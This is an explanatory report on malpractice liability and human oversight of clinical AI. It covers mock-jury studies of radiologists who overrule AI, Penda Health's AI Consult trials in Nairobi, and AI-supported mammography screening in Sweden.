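When the AI had found the abnormality, the share of jurors siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher for the bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the radiologist did not benefit significantly. So the AI could damage her defence but did little to help it, unless jurors also learned how often it was wrong.

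In the brain-bleed story, blame for overruling a correct AI was much lower when people learned the error rate, roughly the same as with no AI. In the cancer story, the same information lowered blame by only 5.6 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

The researchers suggest that people forgive a radiologist's mistake more readily once they know that AI makes mistakes too. This may be right, but an AI with a 1% error rate is very good, so participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed it missed must be hard to see. The 50% figure is also a doubtful excuse, because it means that half of all flagged scans are abnormal, which is a strong reason to look again.

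Jurors may be justified in blaming a radiologist more when the AI was right, because someone who dismisses a warning may have been more careless than someone who never had one. But the participants knew from the story that the warning was correct, while the radiologist had to judge it without knowing that.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues used a brain bleed case again in a 2026 study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In it, 282 people read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and can worsen a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

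In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, and 106 of the 142 people who read that version (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other version, the radiologist read the scan without the AI, then again with it, and reached the same conclusion both times. There, 74 of 140 people (52.9%) sided with the patient. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second percentage is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who had no AI.

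AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, and that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. Deference does not fit the scenario, because the radiologist who read the scan once also rejected the AI's answer. Participants may have thought that two readings showed more care than one, or they may have valued an opinion that the AI could not have influenced. A third version of the scenario, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result visible both times, would help separate these explanations.

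Because the radiologist makes the same mistake and the patient suffers the same injury in both versions, the study measures how careful a radiologist looks to jurors. It cannot show whether a second reading would catch more bleeds. Answering before seeing the AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which had mixed effects on accuracy in the experiments described earlier. A hospital could adopt double reading and reduce its legal risk without catching more bleeds.

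### From a story to a verdict

Participants in these studies read a short text and answered alone. Real jurors would hear experts for both sides and then deliberate, which could strengthen or weaken their first impressions. One limit of the 2026 study, according to AJMC, is that it cannot predict real outcomes. AJMC adds that nobody knows whether double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed.

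Researchers use invented cases because they have few real ones. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and the rest can take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains. Jurors' views still affect settlements because lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

Complaints about AI have begun to appear in Britain. According to a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, the first negligence cases in which AI may have played a part have reached NHS Resolution, the body that deals with such cases against England's National Health Service. HSJ (2026) reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, received eight complaints about inappropriate use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints without a full investigation. There are very few cases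 so far, and we cannot tell from them how a court would treat a doctor who had overruled an AI.

English judges, who decide negligence claims without a jury, would probably start by asking whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did and whether that opinion has a logical basis. If both are true, she is not negligent. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor who declines to follow an AI with better average results is therefore not automatically negligent. On this view, she has a duty to rely on an AI only if her institution has endorsed it and she has enough information to make an informed judgement about its output. This is a legal scholar's argument, and an English court could decide otherwise.

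### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Whether liability encourages deference also depends on how jurors treat a doctor who follows an AI that turns out to be wrong. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer studied this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), using a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and her doctor either followed or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed her, so the AI was wrong when the doctor followed it and right when the doctor rejected it. American adults rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

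In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with new American participants and added German adults and German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. A higher score means the doctor seemed more reasonable.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
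|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

People in every group judged a doctor who followed wrong advice to give the standard dose as more reasonable than one who rejected correct advice to give it. But the doctor who rejected that advice also gave an unusual dose, and people may have objected more to the dose than to rejecting the advice.

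Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of agreeing with the AI from the effect of giving the standard dose. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. For the high dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. Agreeing with the AI therefore added 1.22 points at either dose, more than the 0.68 points added by giving the standard dose.

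By 2023, agreeing with the AI made American adults' judgments only 0.42 points more favorable. Familiarity may have made AI less impressive, but the question's wording had also changed slightly. Among German adults, the effect was 0.30 points for the standard dose and almost zero for the high one. When the AI recommended the high dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference in any group between following and rejecting it. A doctor's legal reason to defer is therefore strongest when the AI recommends what most doctors would do anyway.

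### When deference is the safer choice

Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI in 100 equally serious cases and is right in 60 of them. She makes 40 mistakes if she always overrules it and 60 if she always follows it. Suppose also that she receives two units of blame for each mistake she makes by overruling the AI and one for each mistake she makes by following it. She would then receive 80 units for always overruling it and 60 for always following it. So, like the endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule, she protects herself by deferring, and 20 more patients are harmed than if she had always overruled the AI.

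More generally, let *h* be the chance that she is right when she and the AI disagree, and let *r* be the blame for wrongly overruling divided by the blame for wrongly following. Overruling is safer for her only if

(1 − *h*)*r* < *h*, which means *h* > *r*/(1 + *r*).

If a radiologist would be blamed equally for wrongly overruling the AI and for wrongly following it, she can overrule it whenever she is more likely than the AI to be right. If wrongly overruling it would bring her *r* times as much blame, she must be at least 67% likely to be right when *r* is 2, and at least 75% when *r* is 3, to overrule it without increasing the blame she can expect.

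The mock-jury studies do not supply a value of *r* for radiologists. When the AI flags a brain scan, a radiologist risks missing a bleed if she overrules it and raising a false alarm if she follows it. Bernstein and colleagues did not test how jurors judge false alarms. A false alarm often means a further scan, which patients are less likely to sue over, so she would have a reason to report a possible bleed even without AI. The AI's flag adds to that reason by raising the expected legal cost of missing a bleed by about 30% (72.9/56.3), if the chance of a suit and the size of the damages stay the same.

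An all-clear from the AI puts much less pressure on a radiologist to agree, because jurors blamed her for a missed bleed about as much when the AI had also missed it as when she had worked without AI. Fear of blame should therefore lead radiologists to follow too many alarms rather than too many all-clears. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to agree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests. Some of those tests will also find disease that the radiologist would have missed.

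Some evidence suggests that radiologists feel this pressure. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, 21 worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. But in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-rays in the NHS, radiologists who were at first wary of disagreeing soon became comfortable doing so. NHS patients usually bring claims against the hospital rather than the individual doctor, which may partly explain the difference.

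### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied Duke's sepsis nurses, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

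*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls the technology. The law can have the same effect. *Explainability matters* (2025) points out that manufacturers' liability is narrower as long as a human user remains in control. A company could therefore benefit from requiring a clinician's signature even if the clinician has no time to check the output.

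However, the brain-bleed story is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. The AI worked, the radiologist made the mistake, and nothing in the story suggests that she lacked time or authority. The version in which the AI also missed the bleed comes closer, but participants blamed her no more than when there was no AI, so she did not seem to take on extra blame for the software's failure. The researchers asked only about the radiologist, so participants could not blame the hospital or the developer.

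Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits better when the reviewer lacks one of the four conditions for an effective check, as with the doctor whose roster left her four minutes for twelve discharge letters. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio discuss the *responsibility gap*, in which an AI-supported decision wrongs someone but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. A moral crumple zone can hide such a gap because people blame whoever was closest to the decision.

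Researchers could test this by varying the radiologist's working conditions. Some mock jurors would read that she had 10 minutes for the scan, and others that her hospital allowed her 20 seconds. All would divide the blame among her, the hospital and the developer. If her share hardly fell when she had 20 seconds, she would be in a moral crumple zone.

### What a disagreement can mean

A juror has to decide whether the radiologist met her duty, and that decision can depend mostly on whether she or the AI was right. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that asking who was right is often a poor way to think about a disagreement. They describe a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor, whom they call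 Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Both the clot and the drug could be dangerous, and medical guidelines do not settle which choice is better.

They examine three rules that other writers have proposed for such cases.

- *Defer to the AI.* This is quick and makes use of a system that has learned from many patients. But the AI may not know that this patient looks stable and is afraid of blood thinners after a bad experience.
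- *Let the doctor overrule it.* This keeps a person responsible, but guidelines rarely specify when she should do so, and she may throw away good advice.
- *Ask another doctor.* A colleague can exchange reasons with Dr Parker. But treatment may not be able to wait, and the colleague may suggest something different again.

Pozzi and colleagues object that all three rules treat disagreement as a choice between the doctor and the AI. Dr Parker and the AI may be using different evidence or weighing the same risks differently, and both could be partly right. She might respond by repeating a test, or by choosing a short course of blood thinners she had not considered before. The rules also treat agreement as safe, although a doctor and an AI can agree and both be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol would suit every disagreement.

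This is persuasive for treatment decisions, which often have several reasonable options. It is less helpful when a radiologist has to say whether a stroke patient can safely have t-PA, since the patient either gets the drug or does not. A compromise can also be defensive. An observer could not easily tell whether Dr Parker chose the short course because the AI had made her think again or because it would look better in court.

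The lack of a protocol also leaves doctors more exposed to liability. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) said that following institutional guidelines "protects you from liability". A hospital could offer some of this protection, while leaving the decision to doctors, by requiring them to record their reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI.

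### Who should pay

Physicians and health systems carry most of the liability for AI errors, while manufacturers are comparatively sheltered, according to Medical Economics (2025). The American Medical Association, which represents doctors' interests, wants to change this. Its issue brief, described in Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026), gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate duties and argues that doctors should not have to protect patients from problems outside their control. The association has also called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which also represents doctors' interests, likewise argues that doctors should not automatically absorb liability for tools that others made or installed, as eWeek's *UK Doctors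 Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports.

Making the clinician liable gives an injured patient an identifiable person to hold to account, and gives that person a reason to be careful. But liability also pressures the clinician to defer to the AI, which leads to extra tests. It does little to correct the causes of error that she cannot change, such as her workload or a fault in the model.

The hospital chooses the software and can change the workload. If it had to pay for missed bleeds, it would have more reason to give radiologists time. It might also protect itself by restricting their judgement, for example by ordering a further scan for every patient the AI flags. The pressure to defer would then come from hospital policy instead of fear of a lawsuit. Small hospitals might decide that the financial risk of using AI at all was too great.

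The *developer* knows most about how the model works and can correct it for every hospital at once. Liability would probably raise prices, and a developer that feared lawsuits over missed disease could make its software flag more scans and so produce more false alarms. More accurate software can also lead physicians to rely on it too much. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), an economic model without clinical data, predicts that physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate and too much when it is large, because large liability makes developers invest in accuracy. Developer liability would not help the patient in the brain-bleed story, because the AI had found the bleed.

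*Documented double reading* requires no change in the law and gives the radiologist evidence that she was careful. Its main drawback is the time it takes, as Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). Suppose she reads 80 scans a day at three minutes each, and the AI's reading differs from hers on eight. A second reading of every scan would add four hours. If she read each scan without the AI and looked again only at those eight, she would add 24 minutes. The shorter version would miss cases in which she and the AI made the same mistake, and she would lose any time she now saves by going straight to the areas it marks.

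The patient's lawyer could also use the record against her. If she saw the bleed at first but changed her mind to match the AI, the file would contain her correct first reading. One of the ten physicians interviewed was already uneasy about documenting whether they had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate would take far less of the radiologist's time than double reading. But a rate from the developer's tests could mislead a jury about a hospital where the disease is rarer or more common than it was in those tests. Someone would have to measure the rate locally and keep it up to date.

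### Does blame prevent careless review?

Defenders of individual liability can reply that a radiologist who faces no consequences may stop checking carefully. All ten physicians in the interview study raised the concern that relying on an AI uncritically could count as negligence. For them, the law is a reason to question the AI as well as a reason to agree with it, and broad protection from liability could remove both reasons.

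None of these studies measured whether fear of liability changes how carefully doctors read scans. Researchers could test this by paying radiologists a bonus for each correct reading and varying the penalties for mistakes. One group would lose more for wrongly overruling the AI than for wrongly following it, another would lose the same amount for either mistake, and a third would face no penalty. If the unequal penalty made radiologists defer to the AI, the first group would accept more of its false alarms than the second. If penalties also made radiologists more careful, the third group would make the most mistakes overall.

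In principle, negligence law does not punish a radiologist merely for disagreeing with the AI. Berz explains that a doctor who makes the wrong choice is liable only if that choice was unreasonable. But a jury can easily see that the AI was right and the patient was harmed, while the radiologist's care leaves much less evidence. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants about an extra reading, the share who sided with the patient fell by almost 22 percentage points. Liability is therefore more likely to encourage careful review if a radiologist can prove how she reached her decision.

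Much of that proof would come from the hospital's computer logs, which could record when she opened the scan, how long she looked at it and what she concluded before she saw the AI's result. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information under its control. A hospital would then find it harder to put all the blame on the radiologist if it had kept no logs. If it had kept them, it might have to show a court that it had given her 20 seconds for the scan.

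## An AI consultation assistant in Nairobi clinics

An employer can use computer logs to change how staff work with an AI, long before a court may use them to decide whom to blame. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, used logs this way with a tool called AI Consult. Most of Penda's clinicians are *clinical officers*, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. In Kenya they often work without a senior doctor to ask.

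AI Consult reverses the usual order of checking. The clinician makes a decision, and the software looks for mistakes in it. She still has to oversee the AI by judging whether its criticism is right, since she can harm the patient by ignoring good advice or following bad advice.

### From a button to a traffic light

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to get written advice from a language model. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, with help from training and peer support. But some clinicians pressed the button only when a case seemed difficult, so the tool could not help them when they were confident but wrong.

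The second version, from January 2025, runs without a request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The clinician fills in one part of the electronic record (the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on to another.
2. The software sends everything she has written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a summary of clinical guidelines and of what Penda's clinics can offer.
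3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and requires nothing. Yellow appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up, which she must view and acknowledge before she continues.
5. After a red warning, she can change her decision or leave it as it is. If she changes it, the model checks the record again.

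Njeri, a clinical officer who always makes the final decision herself, described a typical success in WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. AI Consult prompted her to listen to an infant's chest, and she heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She said she would have missed it on any other day.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, which made it awkward to change, so the designers moved the check earlier.

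### The 2025 study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics, choosing them at random within each clinic. The study covers nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The software ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

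In the main part of the study, which began on 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits. These figures imply that the physicians still found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

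The physicians who rated the visits saw only the records, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent drop in errors may therefore be due to better notes rather than better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance about whether it contained an error.

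Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%).

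OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much this could have biased the results, but an independent trial would be more convincing.

### Getting clinicians to act on red warnings

Penda's managers mainly tracked the *left-in-red rate*, the share of visits in which the AI's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had hardly changed what they did. The managers reviewed the warnings, found most of them sound, and in March began what Korom and colleagues call *active deployment*.

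Penda appointed a respected clinician at each clinic as a "peer champion", who explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached colleagues. In training sessions, staff discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red warning. Managers tracked each clinician's left-in-red rate and told clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. Penda also publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, and coaches persuaded them to write during the visit.

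The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The tool's effect on most kinds of error also grew:

| Type of error | Reduction in February | Reduction in March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active deployment, but the change could also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that a change this large would occur about 18% of the time for diagnosis and 7% for treatment even if the tool's true effect had stayed the same.

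Software repairs are a stronger alternative explanation for the improvement. During February, Penda rewrote the model's instructions to stop it recommending tests the clinics did not have, partly to prevent alert fatigue. Its engineers also fixed a fault that had delayed responses when many clinicians used the tool at once. Clinicians cannot act on a warning that arrives after the patient has left, so some of the improvement probably came from these repairs.

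The comparison group rules out anything that affected all clinicians equally, such as a change in the illnesses going around. A better model is also an unlikely explanation, since Penda used GPT-4o for the study. Practice is harder to rule out, because clinicians with the tool were learning to avoid warnings and might have done so without coaching. The share of their visits in which the *first* check was red fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall among the other clinicians. Penda could have separated these causes by finishing the repairs first and then starting coaching at a randomly chosen half of its clinics a month before the rest.

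The improvement may have come from the faster warnings and the coaching (the design-and-training account) or from managers beginning to measure and reward what clinicians did (the institutional account). The study's results fit both explanations. Neither coaching nor ranking gave clinicians more time, but those with the tool spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, against 13.0), so they must have had some time to spare.

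Active deployment also did not work equally well for every clinician. Among clinicians with the lowest left-in-red rates, the rate fell from about 20% to zero, while among those with the highest, it rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that the latter group had generally lost interest.

### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial, designed mainly to find out whether the tool helps patients. The trial ran at all 16 clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025, and the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

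Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other.

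The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the records did find appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often when clinicians had the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

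The trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, so it cannot show whether active deployment helps patients. It also began four days after the earlier study ended. Penda employs just over 100 clinical officers, so many of them must have taken part in both. Any who had used AI Consult in the spring and then worked without it in the trial would have kept habits they had learned from it, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

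### Uptake and oversight

*Uptake* is how often clinicians act on an AI's advice. Oversight also requires them to reject wrong advice, but the left-in-red rate does not count such rejections as successes.

Suppose two clinicians each see 100 patients whose records trigger a red warning, and four of each clinician's warnings are wrong. The first clinician obeys every warning, while the second rejects only the four wrong ones. The second has done the better job, but Penda's ranking would put the first higher, because the first has a left-in-red rate of zero and the second has a rate of 4%. Something like this may have happened, as one clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down. Clinicians could also clear some warnings by adding a sentence to the record without changing the patient's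 care.

Mistakes that the AI misses are a separate problem. Korom and colleagues compared the colour of the AI's last check with the physicians' ratings, using visits from both groups. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error:

| Final colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
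| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours were informative for diagnosis and treatment but uninformative for tests. Even when the treatment was green, the physicians found an error in a third of visits. A clinician could lower her left-in-red rate to zero without ever questioning a green tick. In one case that staff reported to Penda's safety team, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy and the AI did not suggest a safer one.

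Ignoring the AI can be worse. Early in the study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red warnings did not always appear at that stage.

### When the advice was wrong

The best evidence on how clinicians handle bad advice comes from the first version of the tool. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had pressed the button. The panel judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 67 of these (58%), but they adopted only 22% of the beneficial advice. The researchers found no patient who had come to harm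 as a result.

Penda's own audit of 100 earlier cases had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be well below one in a thousand, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

Clinicians may have seemed to prefer bad advice to good because they tended to keep to their original plans. In many of the cases that the panel considered most serious, the AI had endorsed a mistake the clinician had already made. The clinician could "adopt" that advice just by carrying on, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing something. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits. The AI's agreement may still have done harm if it reassured a clinician who would otherwise have reconsidered.

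Some clinicians caught dangerous advice. In one reported case, the clinician overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. In another, the clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

For the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red warnings from the second version. The experts considered 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4%.

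Clinicians rejected 232 of these warnings outright. The experts considered at most 42 of those unsafe, so at least 190 of the rejections (82%) were of advice they did not consider unsafe. Penda therefore had good reason to encourage clinicians to follow the warnings, and a clinician who obeyed every red warning would probably have done better than most of her colleagues. But she would also have followed all the bad advice, and her managers could not have noticed this from her left-in-red rate.

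Penda could instead score clinicians on how often experts consider their responses to warnings justified, which would reward them for rejecting bad warnings. Reviewing ten warnings for each clinician would take about 1,000 reviews, as many as the trial's experts completed. Ten cases are too few to rank individuals fairly, but a coach could discuss them with the clinician, including any in which she was right and the AI was wrong.

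### Busier and poorer clinics

Penda is unusually well equipped. It has had electronic records since 2017, its clinics have laboratories and pharmacies, and its managers can monitor more than 8,000 AI checks a day. A clinic with paper records could not run AI Consult or calculate a left-in-red rate. Even at Penda, clinicians told Obong’o and colleagues that poor internet connections delayed the AI's advice.

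Time would be a further obstacle. A clinician who spends eight hours with patients can see 37 at 13.0 minutes a visit, but only 29 at 16.4 minutes. The median visit in the trial lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, so the added time may be much smaller when nobody presses clinicians to respond to warnings. In a clinic that already turns patients away, even a small delay could cancel the benefit of better decisions.

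Before it used any AI, Penda had raised its clinicians' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% with simpler software and other improvements, which left fewer mistakes for AI Consult to catch. A poorer clinic that still makes those mistakes could benefit more, provided it has the drugs and tests that the AI recommends.

Some of Penda's approach has worked in rural Kenya. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* describes a different tool, which staff in four newborn units used for 550 babies. It works offline, and human coaches support the staff. Experts judged 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct. A nurse with several sick babies and no doctor nearby would struggle to catch the remaining 10%.

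Ranking clinicians is much cheaper than coaching them or giving them longer appointments, so a clinic with little money might copy only the ranking. Its staff could then improve their scores most quickly by obeying every red warning without considering whether it was right.

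## Cancer screening in Sweden and Poland

A breast screening programme examines women who feel well, and fewer than one in a hundred has cancer. Every patient at a Nairobi clinic needs a clinician's attention, but a screening programme can choose which scans get more of it. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI to help make that choice. In Poland, doctors who had started using AI to look for growths in the bowel found fewer of them when they worked without it. Their results are evidence about whether people can still take over when the software fails.

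### Two readers for every mammogram

In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference may settle doubtful cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that this helps programmes achieve high *sensitivity* (the share of cancers that screening finds) and high *specificity* (the share of women without cancer whom it clears). It also takes a lot of work from radiologists, who are in short supply and read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal.

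Researchers in Sweden tested an arrangement that needs fewer readings by radiologists in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Radiologists still read every scan, with one reading those that scored 1 to 9 and two reading those that scored 10.

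According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. That figure gives a rough idea of how many scans had two readers. If *r* is the share that did, each scan needed an average of 1 + *r* readings instead of 2, so

(1 − *r*)/2 = 0.44, which gives *r* = 0.12.

About one scan in eight had a second reader.

### What the trial found

The most important test of a screening programme is how many *interval cancers* occur, meaning cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive. Swedish women attend screening every 18 months to two years, so the researchers could not finish counting them until December 2025. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.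 The recall and false-positive rates below come from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez summarises. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
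| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that limit. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is good evidence that halving the reading for most women did little or no harm, but only weak evidence that it prevented interval cancers. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline is therefore too confident. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the researchers present these counts as descriptive.

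The detection rates imply that radiologists found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening. Some would have grown and been harder to treat by the time they were found. Others might never have caused the woman any harm, and doctors call finding such cancers *overdiagnosis*. The European panel thinks the additional detections are more likely to be a benefit than overdiagnosis, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next round of screening could help settle the question, since radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the additional ones were simply found earlier. Overdiagnosis would also inflate the sensitivity figure, because every cancer found at screening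 counts as a success.

### Decisions that belong to the programme

A Swedish radiologist decides whether a scan looks suspicious, but she does not make three choices that affect every woman in the programme: the score at which a scan gets a second reader, whether the software's marks appear on her screen, and which version of the software the region runs.

A new software version can change screening substantially without any radiologist noticing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the MASAI software on past Norwegian mammograms. The older version, which MASAI had used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of those cancers that only one radiologist looked at, from 12.9% to 6.5%. It would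 make almost no difference for interval cancers, because both versions gave the top score to about 45% of them. A programme would also have to check whether the new version gave more scans a 10 overall, since that would use up some of the saved time.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, which divided the work differently. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans that the AI scored above a preset threshold went to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had passed them. The researchers found this better than conventional reading. This method protects the radiologists' first opinions from the software's influence but doesn't reduce their reading time.

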